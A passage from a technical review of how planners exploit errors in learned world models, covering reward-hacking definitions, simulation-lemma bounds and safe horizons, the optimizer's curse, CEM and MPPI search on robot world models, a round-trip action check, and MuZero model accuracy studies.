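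Restricting a planner to good policies therefore doesn't remove the reversed pairs, but it limits how much return the planner can lose by choosing the wrong policy from a pair, since the true returns of two policies within 0.1 of the true optimum can't differ by more than 0.1. In the example, the policy with $x=0.98$ and $y=1$ has a true return of 6.94 and a predicted return of 6.46. The policy with $x=1$ and $y=0.95$ has a true return of 6.95 and a predicted return of 6.45. The model ranks the first policy higher, so a planner that chooses it loses 0.01 of true return.

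### Reward hacking, and why finite sets don't settle the matter

The definition is adapted from one for reward hacking, in which a program optimises a stand-in for its real objective and does badly on the objective itself. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen never reverses a pair, though it gives equal scores to some policies that differ in value to the owner.

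Skalse and colleagues had already proved the open-set theorem for rewards. Their proof relies on a policy's return being linear in the rewards. Return isn't linear in the transition probabilities, because changing one of them also changes how often the process reaches every later state. The gradient argument works with returns directly, so it doesn't need linearity, and it gives the reward-hacking theorem as a special case.

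If a transition model wrongly ranks $\pi'$ above $\pi$, one can build a reward function that does the same in the real environment, by rewarding each state and action according to how much more often $\pi'$ visits it than $\pi$ does. But a reward function can also cause reversals that no transition model can. Suppose one reward function rewards action $a_1$ and another rewards action $a_2$, whatever the state. They rank the policies "always $a_1$" and "always $a_2$" in opposite orders, but changing the transition model cannot reverse the order of these policies, because the state has no effect on their reward.

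The results also differ for finite sets of policies. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues proved that any true reward has some imperfect substitute that reverses nothing on the set. One gradually changes the true reward into its negative. The order has to flip along the way, and when the first pair of policies is about to change places, the two are tied. The reward at that point merges two ranks without reversing any. (Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the proof needs one more condition, that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on a single line.)

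There is no such guarantee for transition models. The counterexample has two states and three policies. Whatever the transitions are, one policy earns 1 at every step, another earns 0, and the third falls in between. Every possible transition model therefore ranks the policies correctly, so no model gives an imperfect ranking that only creates ties. The counterexample disproves the guarantee but doesn't reveal a danger, because there is no ranking error for a planner to exploit.

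Finite sets can still contain reversed pairs. In the earlier one-action example, where the model confused the success rates of *a* and *b*, it reversed the policies "always *a*" and "always *b*". In the example with two situations, the four deterministic policies have true returns of 3, 4, 6 and 7 and predicted returns of 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5, so the model ranks them correctly. It is an open question which tasks and finite policy sets allow an imperfect model that reverses no pairs.

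### How much horizon a model error allows

Since some reversal is almost always present, it is more useful to ask how large it can be. The standard tool is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It bounds how far a policy's value can move when the transition probabilities are slightly wrong. Let the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and be known, and let

$$\delta=\tfrac12\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\big|p(s'|s,a)-\tilde p(s'|s,a)\big|.$$

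This is the largest total variation distance between the true and modelled distributions over next states, or roughly the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong states. The lemma is then

$$\big|v_\pi(s)-\tilde v_\pi(s)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\quad\text{for every state and policy.}$$

The effective horizon, $h=1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that matter. It is 10 when $\gamma=0.9$. The bound equals $h(h-1)\delta$, so it grows with the square of the horizon.

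Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this is too pessimistic at long horizons. The usual proof lets a fresh share $\delta$ of the probability go astray at every step, until more than all of it has gone. They tracked instead how much of the two state distributions still overlaps, which after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\delta)^t$. Their bound can't be improved:

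$$B=h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

With $\delta=0.01$ and a horizon of 11, the old bound is 1.1 and the new bound is exactly 1. If the horizon is 100 instead, the old bound is 99 and the new bound is about 50, while no policy's return can exceed 100.

If the model's estimate of any policy's return is off by at most $B$, the policy that is optimal in the model has a true return at most $2B$ below that of the best policy. In the worst case, the estimate is $B$ too low for the best policy and $B$ too high for the chosen one. The same reasoning applies to any pair of policies. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) includes a version of this result, in which two policies keep their order in the model if their true returns differ by more than twice the worst-case error.

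To allow for small reversals, Bhamidipaty and colleagues call a model $\varepsilon$-exploitable if some pair is reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi')>\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi')-\hat J(\pi)>\varepsilon .$$

Adding the two inequalities shows that the model's errors on the two policies must total more than $2\varepsilon$. Neither error can exceed $B$, so this is impossible when $B\le\varepsilon$. Solving $B=\varepsilon$ for the horizon gives what they call the safe horizon:

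$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}+\sqrt{\Big(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\Big)^2+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}\,.$$

If the effective horizon is no longer than $H$, the model is not $\varepsilon$-exploitable on any set of policies. A simpler rule, slightly stricter than necessary, is to keep the horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$.

If $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step and the designer tolerates reversals worth one step of full reward. The square root is $\sqrt{0+100}=10$, so the safe horizon is $1+10=11$ steps, or a discount factor of about 0.91, compared with 10 steps under the square-root rule. Long horizons need very accurate models. With the same tolerance, a horizon of 21 steps requires $\delta=0.0025$, and a horizon of 100 requires about 0.0001.

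A two-state example shows that the formula can't be relaxed in general. The first state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the second gives none and has no exit. In reality, action 0 always stays in the first state, while action 1 has a 1% chance of falling into the second. The model has the two actions swapped, so the planner picks action 1. At a horizon of 11, action 0 is worth 11 and action 1 is worth 10. At a horizon of 100, they are worth 100 and about 50.

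Most models do not fail this badly. In a three-state problem with $\gamma=0.9$, Bhamidipaty and colleagues searched random transition models for exploitable ones and reported two. One had $\delta=0.81$, which allows reversals of up to 8.79, but its largest actual reversal was 0.66. The other had a smaller $\delta$, 0.64, but its largest reversal was greater, at 4.35. So $\delta$ is a poor guide to which of two bad models will do more harm.

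The definition of $\varepsilon$-exploitation also has a gap, because it requires a large margin in both the true and the predicted returns. Suppose two policies have true returns of 10 and 0, and the model predicts 5.0 and 5.1. The model doesn't count as 0.1-exploitable, yet a planner choosing between the two loses 10. The safe horizon protects against this, since it keeps every policy's error below $\varepsilon$ and so the planner's loss below $2\varepsilon$. In the worked case, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 11.

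### Value-equivalent models and total variation

A model that gives every policy its correct value also ranks every pair of policies correctly, so it isn't exploitable at any horizon. A model can also rank policies correctly without exact values. The value-aware model of the machine undervalues setting *a*, but it still ranks every stationary policy correctly because, in both the model and reality, a policy's return rises with the probability of choosing *a* while the machine is running. Being unexploitable is therefore a weaker condition than value equivalence for all policies, but a stronger one than a planner needs, which is only that the model get the top policy right.

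The safe horizon, however, depends on total variation, which counts every error in probability whether or not it affects value. Suppose a model of the machine predicts that under setting *a* it runs with probability 0.6 and overheats with probability 0.4, when in fact it runs with probability 0.6 and jams with probability 0.4. Since the two stoppages are worth the same, all the model's values are exactly right. But $\delta$ is 0.4, so with $\varepsilon=1$ the safe horizon is about 2.6 steps.

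The mismatch can be much worse. Grimm and colleagues constructed an example in which part of the state, such as the background of an image, has no effect on value. Their model keeps that part fixed at every step and is otherwise exact, so it gives the right value for every policy whose value doesn't depend on the background. A policy that chose its actions by the background could get a different value in the model. If the real background changes at random among 100 equally likely images, $\delta$ is 0.99. The formula then allows a horizon of about 2.0 steps for $\varepsilon=1$ and 1.1 steps for $\varepsilon=0.1$, where a horizon of 1 means considering only the immediate reward. Yet a planner choosing among the policies with correct values could use this model to find the best of them at any horizon.

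This is an inference from the formula, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues don't work through the case. The inference is consistent with their theorem, which gives a sufficient condition for safety. It implies that a short safe horizon is not evidence against a value-equivalent model.

Their proof suggests a better test for such models. The proof uses $\delta$ only to bound the value error for every policy, and any other way of getting that bound would do. At $\gamma=0.9$, the value-aware model of the machine misestimates the value of any stationary policy by at most 0.51. So if it ranks two policies in the wrong order, the gap between their values can't exceed 0.51 both in the model and in reality. Such a bound is hard to establish for policies that the log doesn't cover.

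Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, write the error in a form that suits decision-aware models. If the model's rewards are right,

$$J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}[\tilde v_\pi(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tilde p}[\tilde v_\pi(s')]\Big],$$

where $\rho_\pi$ is the policy's real footprint. Confusing two states costs nothing here if the model gives them the same value. The error in ranking two policies is the difference between their two errors, so whatever the errors have in common cancels. It cancels best when the policies visit similar states and the model is wrong about them in similar ways. A planner that has moved far from the logged policy has less reason to expect this.

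### Whether a planner meets the reversed pair

The open-set theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will find it or that the loss will be large. In the example with two situations, the planner reached the best policy anyway. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about rewards, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem also covers only finitely many states and actions, which excludes most robot models. Extending it to continuous problems is future work.

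*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a definition of reward hacking that is closer to actual harm. It counts a case as reward hacking only when the policy optimised for the substitute reward does worse, by the true reward, than a base policy that people already trust. Applied to transition models, with the logged policy as the base, this definition would not count the example with two situations. It would still count the earlier model that confused the success rates of *a* and *b*, because the planner scored 2 and the logged coin toss scored 4. This definition seems more useful for deciding whether to deploy a planner. However, it requires running the optimised policy or estimating its true return, whereas the ranking definition can be used to prove things about a model before any planning.

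Most tests find that robot world models rank existing policies well. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared predicted and real success rates for eight variants of one policy, and the video model ranked them accurately. The study's error score weights each reversed pair by the real difference between the two policies, so swapping two nearly equal policies adds little to the score. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports a world model that ranked eight policies in exactly the same order as the LIBERO simulator, with success rates from 29.3% to 85.0%.

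A comparison model in the *PrimeSim* study did worse. Its predictions correlated well with the simulator's results overall (0.91), but it underrated the three strongest policies. They succeeded 79%, 82% and 85% of the time in the simulator, and the model's predictions were 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points too low, at about 67%, 69% and 67%. The best policy came narrowly last of the three, so anyone using the model to choose a policy would have passed over it.

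The ranking can also depend on how many sampling steps the model uses. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) used tasks from *WorldGym* to compare five video models on three robot policies. With only two sampling steps, the models trained purely to reconstruct images ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on real robots. The models trained for predictability over time kept the real order.

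In these studies the researchers chose the policies beforehand. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a modelling error. Ariq and Ahmad tested something close to this. For each of two simulated tasks, running and walking, they trained 45 policies with three standard algorithms and fitted a model to 500,000 pooled transitions. The model put about 2% of policy pairs in the wrong order on the running task and about 10% on the walking task (Kendall's $\tau$ between predicted and real returns was 0.962 and 0.800, where 1 is perfect agreement). On the walking task, it reversed 4.4% of pairs from the same training run but 19.1% of pairs from runs with different random seeds. On the running task, it did not rank policies from the same run more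 accurately.

They then froze the models and gave ten policies per task 500 further training steps against them. The reversal rates were now 30% and 20%, and real returns fell by 22 and 29 points on average. Predicted returns fell too, by 5 and 17 points. Mostly the policies got worse and the models predicted only part of the decline, so the optimiser was not steadily finding behaviour that the model overrated. In one case the real return dropped from 328.8 to 150.0 while the predicted return rose from 371.6 to 372.9. This is a small test of short optimisation runs on two tasks, and a planner that searches harder may behave differently. But it shows that a model can rank a fixed collection of policies almost perfectly and still fail to predict a large drop in the real return of a policy trained against it.

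## Why more search can make a plan worse

The short training runs in Ariq and Ahmad's test did not consistently find behaviour that the model overrated. A planner that compares thousands of candidates has many more chances to find such behaviour. It keeps the candidates with the highest predicted returns, and a prediction can be high because the plan is good or because the model's error happens to favour it.

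### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a planner compares $N$ equally good plans, and the model's prediction for each has an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. No single prediction is biased. But the planner picks the plan with the most favourable error, and the average size of that error is

$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\varphi(x)\,dx ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$. On average the model overrates the winner by 0.85σ if there are three plans, 1.54σ if there are ten, about 2.5σ if there are 100 and about 3.2σ if there are 1,000.

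*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that doesn't require normally distributed errors. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. Its error, the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. Since the best option's error averages zero, the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value.

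Expected disappointment is greatest when the options' true values are equal. With three options, it is 0.85σ when the true values are equal, 0.54σ when they are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07σ when they are three standard deviations apart. The last two figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007), because the original paper's figures of 0.22σ and 0.00σ were too low. Errors that the options share also add less to the disappointment than independent errors do.

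A plan can fall short of its estimate and still be a good choice. If all the plans are equally good, picking an overrated one does no harm. If their true returns vary normally with the same standard deviation, σ, as the estimation errors, then on average half of the winner's apparent lead over the average plan is real. Comparing 1,000 plans instead of 10 would then raise the winner's true lead from about 1.1σ to 2.3σ, so more search would still find a better plan. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting estimates by this sort of calculation, which removes the expected disappointment. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probabilities.

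More search makes the chosen plan worse when the model makes its largest errors on bad plans. Suppose a planner samples equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar plans. The true returns of the familiar plans have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model predicts them exactly. The unfamiliar plans all return 0, but the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 3.

| Plans of each kind | Best familiar plan: predicted and true return | Best unfamiliar plan: predicted return | Best unfamiliar plan: true return |
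|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 8.2 | 9.7 | 0 |

These are averages. With ten plans of each kind, the planner usually picks a familiar one and gets about 6.5. With a thousand of each, it usually picks an unfamiliar one and gets nothing, even though it has found a better familiar plan than before.

### Longer horizons and overfitting

A planner can also search more by looking further ahead. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a form of overfitting, in which a program has so many rules to choose from that it picks one that fits chance patterns in its data. In the paper, the planner can use a discount factor $\gamma$ lower than $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, the discount factor that defines the task.

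For fixed rewards, let $\Pi_\gamma$ be the set of deterministic policies that are optimal for at least one choice of transition probabilities. At $\gamma=0$ the set contains a single policy, barring ties, because only the immediate reward counts. Raising $\gamma$ never removes a policy, because we can change the transition probabilities to keep it optimal. If we give every state the right amount of extra probability of staying where it is, every policy's value under the higher discount factor is the same fixed multiple of its old value, so the same policy remains optimal. Unless the highest reward is available in every state, the set eventually grows to at least $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|-2}$ policies. For 10 states and 2 actions, this lower bound is 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies.

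Suppose the learner knows the rewards and estimates the transition probabilities from $n$ samples of each state-action pair. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\eta$, the loss from planning with $\gamma$ is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}||\Pi_\gamma|}{\eta}}\,,$$

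where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The term on the left is the cost of neglecting later rewards and shrinks as $\gamma$ rises. The term on the right is the cost of errors in the model, and it grows.

This bound adds a dependence on the number of policies, but the effect is modest because that number appears inside a logarithm and a square root. With 10 states, 2 actions and $\eta=0.05$, going from one policy to all 1,024 raises the right-hand term by 43%. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by 25 through the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ alone. So a longer horizon increases this bound mainly because errors accumulate, as in the simulation lemma, and less because it adds policies.

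The experiments used 1,000 random decision processes of this size, with $\gamma_{\text{eval}}=0.99$ and models fitted to between 5 and 50 short runs of random actions. The loss was U-shaped in the planning discount factor $\gamma$, whose best value was on average well below 0.99 and rose with the amount of data. When measured in the learned model, the policy's return kept rising with the horizon even where its true return had begun to fall. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports the same U-shape for three ways of limiting the policies the planner can choose: a lower discount factor, more random exploration and simpler policies.

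### Cross-entropy search on released models

The clearest measurements of search making plans worse come from robot models that work on images. Such a model encodes a camera image as a list of numerical features and predicts how a sequence of actions will change them. The planner looks for actions whose predicted final features are closest to those of a goal image. These models are trained to predict features, without any reward or value in the loss, so they are not value-equivalent. Planners still exploit their errors, so exploitation is not limited to models fitted with decision-aware methods.

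*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies the released versions of three such models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. The usual planner for them is the cross-entropy method (CEM). It draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, fits a new sampling distribution to those 30, and repeats this 30 times. Its plan is the mean of the last distribution. Each round samples near the sequences kept in the previous round, so a few sequences whose predicted cost is too low can pull the whole search towards them. MuZero's policy prior gives its tree search some protection against this, but standard CEM has no equivalent.

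Tian and colleagues tested the effect of extra planning iterations by executing the current plan after each one, always from the same starting position. On the Wall task, where an agent has to get through a door into another room, plans made with DINO-WM succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 iterations, 39% after 30, and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Success fell much less with LeWM on Cube, where a robot arm moves a block (68% at best and 64% at the end), and on TwoRoom, another navigation task (80% at best and 77% at the end).

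They also compared predicted and true costs for 50 candidates within a single iteration on Wall. At iteration 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By iteration 20, only 44% did, so the planner was selecting mostly on model error.

Tian and colleagues then tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Some used MPPI, which resembles CEM but weights every candidate by its predicted cost instead of keeping a fixed number. For each, they counted the problems that the plan solved at some iteration and calculated the share of these that the final plan failed. The last column shows the success rate with their proposed repair, the round-trip check.

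| Model and task | Planner | Solved at some iteration | Share lost by the final plan | Final success | With round-trip check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 111 | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 122 | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 137 | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 110 | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 151 | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
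| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 152 | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 104 | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM, PushT | CEM | 178 | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 48 | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 46 | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

(For MPPI, the success rates are for a sampled plan and the share lost is for the mean plan.)

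Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and six lost at most 8%. The problem looks worse when measured by the share lost than by the success rate. On Cube, CEM lost 25 of the 152 problems it had solved at some point, but its success rate fell only four points from its best iteration, because later iterations also solved new problems. The losses weren't random, since in every case where Tian and colleagues could compare the two plans (61 on Wall and 21 on Cube), the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the earlier successful one.

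Novelty scores, which flag unusual plans, mostly failed to identify the bad ones. Tian and colleagues measured how often each score ranked a failing plan as more suspicious than a successful one, where guessing would give 0.5. Predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did no better than guessing (0.47 and 0.46), and the best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. The search had selected plans whose predicted final states look like the goal, so those states also look like ordinary training data.

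Restricting CEM to actions within the range of the training data raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52 but lowered it on Cube and TwoRoom. On Cube, CEM had used hardly any out-of-range actions before the restriction. The bad plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

Gradient-based search can go wrong in the same way. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) followed a gradient planner at 720 points in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze. The true distance to the target fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten optimisation steps and was 23.4 after ninety. The gap between true and predicted distance nearly doubled during the search, from 8.6 to 16.7.

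The same study tested how well one frozen model ranked sets of eight action sequences, where guessing would pick the best one 12.5% of the time. The model picked the best sequence 27% of the time when the sequences came from recorded data, but only 12% of the time when they came from eight separate gradient searches. World models have ranked existing policies well in tests, but a model can pass such a test and still be useless for choosing among plans optimised against it.

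### The round-trip check and the faulty Wall data

Tian and colleagues' repair uses the fact that a plan comes with its own actions. They train a small network to infer, from two consecutive states, what the agent did in between. They then apply it to the states that the model predicts for a plan and compare its answer with the planned actions. A large mismatch $r(a)$ suggests that the predicted journey doesn't belong to those actions. The planner adds the mismatch to the predicted cost $\hat c(a)$ of a plan $a$:

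$$\tilde c(a)=\hat c(a)+\beta\,\frac{\operatorname{sd}(\hat c)}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}\,r(a).$$

The two standard deviations, taken over the current candidates, put both terms on the same scale, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The models in the study predict one state for every five actions, and many different sets of five actions lead to the same state. If the network had to infer each action separately, it would therefore penalise good plans too, so it infers only the sum of the five. On TwoRoom, a network given two consecutive states could predict the sum almost perfectly, but its predictions of the individual actions were no better than guessing their average.

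The check raised success in all seven combinations that had heavy losses, significantly in five of them, and added between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time. On Wall with CEM, the success rate was 0.76 with the check, compared with 0.61 when penalising disagreement among five copies of the model, 0.56 when stopping the search at its best iteration, and 0.45 when tripling the number of candidates without the check.

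These gains are for plans that the agent follows to the end. If it stops partway and plans again, it can recover from a bad plan. The gain on Wall then almost disappears (0.88 without the check, 0.89 with it), partly because the standard procedure there stops each search after ten iterations. On Cube, success still rose from 0.70 to 0.81. In the six combinations with few losses, the check did not significantly improve success, and in five of them success was lower with it.

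The results on Wall come from a labelling error in DINO-WM's training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored position labels record only one. The model learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how far an action changes the agent's position. CEM exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected labels, CEM's success rose from 0.39 to 0.82 and the share of problems lost fell from 52% to 5%. The same fine-tuning with the original labels barely helped.

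The model's validation loss looked normal throughout because the held-out data contained the same mistake. Retraining on the planner's own trajectories would not have helped if the new labels had the same fault. Four of the seven combinations with heavy losses are on Wall, the task with the faulty data, so Cube and Reacher are better evidence of what happens without a known fault in the data. Compared with Wall, the losses are smaller on Cube (16% and 17%) but almost as large on Reacher (47%).

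### When search is not the culprit

Some studies find little sign that harder optimisation exploits a model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) compares CEM and MPPI with a gradient-based planner that starts from a sampled plan and improves it through successive convex approximations. The tasks were two simulated navigation problems with hazards. The world model also predicts rewards and values, so it is closer to a decision-aware model than the purely visual models are.

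Every planner predicted a higher return than it later received, by about 2.1 at a horizon of ten steps and about 2.5 at thirty. The gradient-based planner overestimated its return no more than the samplers did, apart from a negligible difference at thirty steps. Younger expected some overestimation in any case, because the training method deliberately biases the value estimates towards the better outcomes in the data.

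More sampling did little harm here. On the easier task, giving the samplers 128 times as many sequences raised MPPI's return from 0.87 to 1.15 and left CEM's nearly unchanged (0.98 and 0.94), but CEM hit a hazard in 26% of episodes instead of 18%. On the harder task, both samplers earned more. This is evidence against assuming that gradients are especially dangerous. But it compares one kind of optimisation with another, so all the planners may still have been exploiting the model. It also covers only tasks with two-dimensional actions, where a sampler can search thoroughly.

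In other cases the planner scores plans by the wrong measure. A controller often optimises a plan of $H$ steps, executes only the first $K$, and then plans again. Vesessook and Yang point out in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that scoring the state at step $H$ judges the plan at a point the controller never directly reaches. Scoring the state at step $K$ instead fixed the failures on PushT and TwoRoom, and adding up costs along the way fixed many on a broader set of tasks. Better scoring wasn't enough on a navigation task where the direct route is misleading. The best single cost reached 26.5% success there, while planning through intermediate waypoints reached 78.8% to 92.7%.

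A planner can also fail because it has searched too little. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated this cause from scoring errors by computing the model's predicted cost for a plan known to work. If that cost is lower than the cost of every plan the planner tried, the planner missed the working plan, and more search might help. Otherwise, the model gives a failing plan an equal or lower cost. On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, the planner missed the working plan in 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, this happened in none of its 67 failures.

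Searching four times as many candidates had the effects one would expect from this. With DINO-WM, it raised success on PushT from 62 to 70 of 96 problems. On Metaworld, it lowered the predicted cost of nearly every plan, but success fell from 45 to 43 of 112. The results with JEPA-WM were less clear-cut, with small gains on both.

Jia and colleagues also found that 19 of 25 failures on Wall were missed solutions. This finding and that of Tian and colleagues can both be right, though they seem to conflict. CEM may abandon a good plan for an overrated one without ever trying the known path through the door, which scores better than either. The studies also used different sets of problems. Jia and colleagues raised success on Wall from 39 to 59 of 64 problems by starting the search from recorded demonstrations.

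Differences between tasks could explain the contrast between PushT and Metaworld, so Jia and colleagues also kept the task fixed and degraded the model by storing the numbers in DINO-WM's PushT predictor at lower and lower precision. On 32 development problems, the share of failures in which the model did not rate the known solution as better rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at six bits and 100% at three.

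## Measurements on agents with value-equivalent models

Most of the planners that did worse with longer searches used models trained to predict image features. A model trained on rewards and values might fail differently. In the most direct test of such a model, He, Moerland and colleagues trained MuZero agents on three small problems and checked each agent's model against the real environment (*What model does MuZero learn?*, 2023, revised 2024).

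They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Training lasted 100,000 steps on Cart Pole, a million on Lunar Lander and 500,000 on Breakout, and they saved copies of each agent along the way. Their measure of error starts from a real state and a sequence of $h$ actions. It compares the rewards $r$ that those actions earn with the rewards $\hat r$ that the model predicts:

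$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\hat r_{t+k}\right|.$$

For a policy, the measure averages the difference over the sequences the policy might choose and then takes the absolute value, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. It does not use the agent's value network.

### Accuracy away from the agent's own policy

The agent's own policy should be the easiest for a model to evaluate, because that policy collected the training data. He et al. measured the models' errors on this policy at horizons up to the number of steps the model was unrolled in training, which was ten for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five for Breakout. Errors were close to zero at the shortest horizons and grew steadily at longer ones. The models therefore weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced their data, though some of this error may come from faults in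 MuZero's loss.

The test of behaviour other than the agent's own started from states in the agent's play and covered every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two problems, or 256 sequences per state. In all three problems, the model's error was larger on sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern became clearer later in training, possibly because the agents' choices had become more predictable by then.

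No sensible policy would choose many of those sequences. A third test therefore used the saved copies to evaluate an agent's policy from one stage of training with the same agent's model from another stage. Each model was most accurate on the policy from its own stage. On Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models gave very inaccurate evaluations of the later, better policies. The effect was weaker on Breakout, where five steps may be too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards. Over 50 steps the mismatch was more pronounced, but ordinary error also built up more.

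This third test comes closest to the planner's situation, since an early planner can only find the later policy if its model assigns that policy a higher value. The test may understate the problem, because its states came from the early agent's own play and the later policy had only a few steps to reach unfamiliar states. However, these agents kept playing while they learned, so an agent whose model overrated an action would probably take it at some point and learn from the result. An agent that learns offline, as some versions of MuZero do, gets no such correction.

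Absolute errors don't show whether the early models rated the later policies too high or too low. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a related test of TD-MPC2, a control agent that learns a model together with value networks, on the task of making a simulated dog run. The experimenters trained one copy without its planner, then used its value networks to estimate the returns of episodes from a much stronger agent. The networks greatly underestimated the returns and predicted nearly the same value for every episode. An error like this can make the planner miss a good policy, but it doesn't steer the planner towards a bad one.

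In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder to turn MuZero's hidden states back into boards and screens so that they could examine its predictions. They studied agents for 9x9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Errors again generally grew as the model rolled further forward, and grew more in the Atari games. The final models were also less accurate on positions from the earliest training games than on those from recent games. All five agents had an extra loss for reconstructing observations, and the Atari agents had another that kept predicted hidden states consistent with encoded ones. These losses evidently don't stop errors from growing with the horizon, though they may slow the growth.

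### What the policy prior does

He et al. next tested whether an agent could plan with its model when nothing steered the search towards familiar actions. They replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions. They also removed the value network and evaluated the leaves of the search tree with random rollouts in the model, so that good value estimates couldn't make up for a bad model.

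On Cart Pole, this free search worked to some extent but did much worse than the same search with the true model. On Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. With the prior restored, planning with enough simulations improved on the prior alone on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning with the true model. On Breakout, planning never beat the prior.

The complete failures probably have two causes. Random rollouts consist largely of actions the agent wouldn't take, and they were much longer than those used in training (up to 128 steps instead of ten on Lunar Lander, and up to 32 instead of five on Breakout). The experiment doesn't separate their effects.

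The prior would help any tree search by saving time on bad moves. With an inaccurate model it has a second effect, which follows from MuZero's search rule. Let $N$ be the number of simulations so far, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions, $P(a)$ the prior, and $\hat\pi(a)=\frac{1+N(a)}{|\mathcal{A}|+N}$ roughly the share of simulations that tried action $a$. If $c$ is the slowly growing bracket in the rule, the exploration bonus equals

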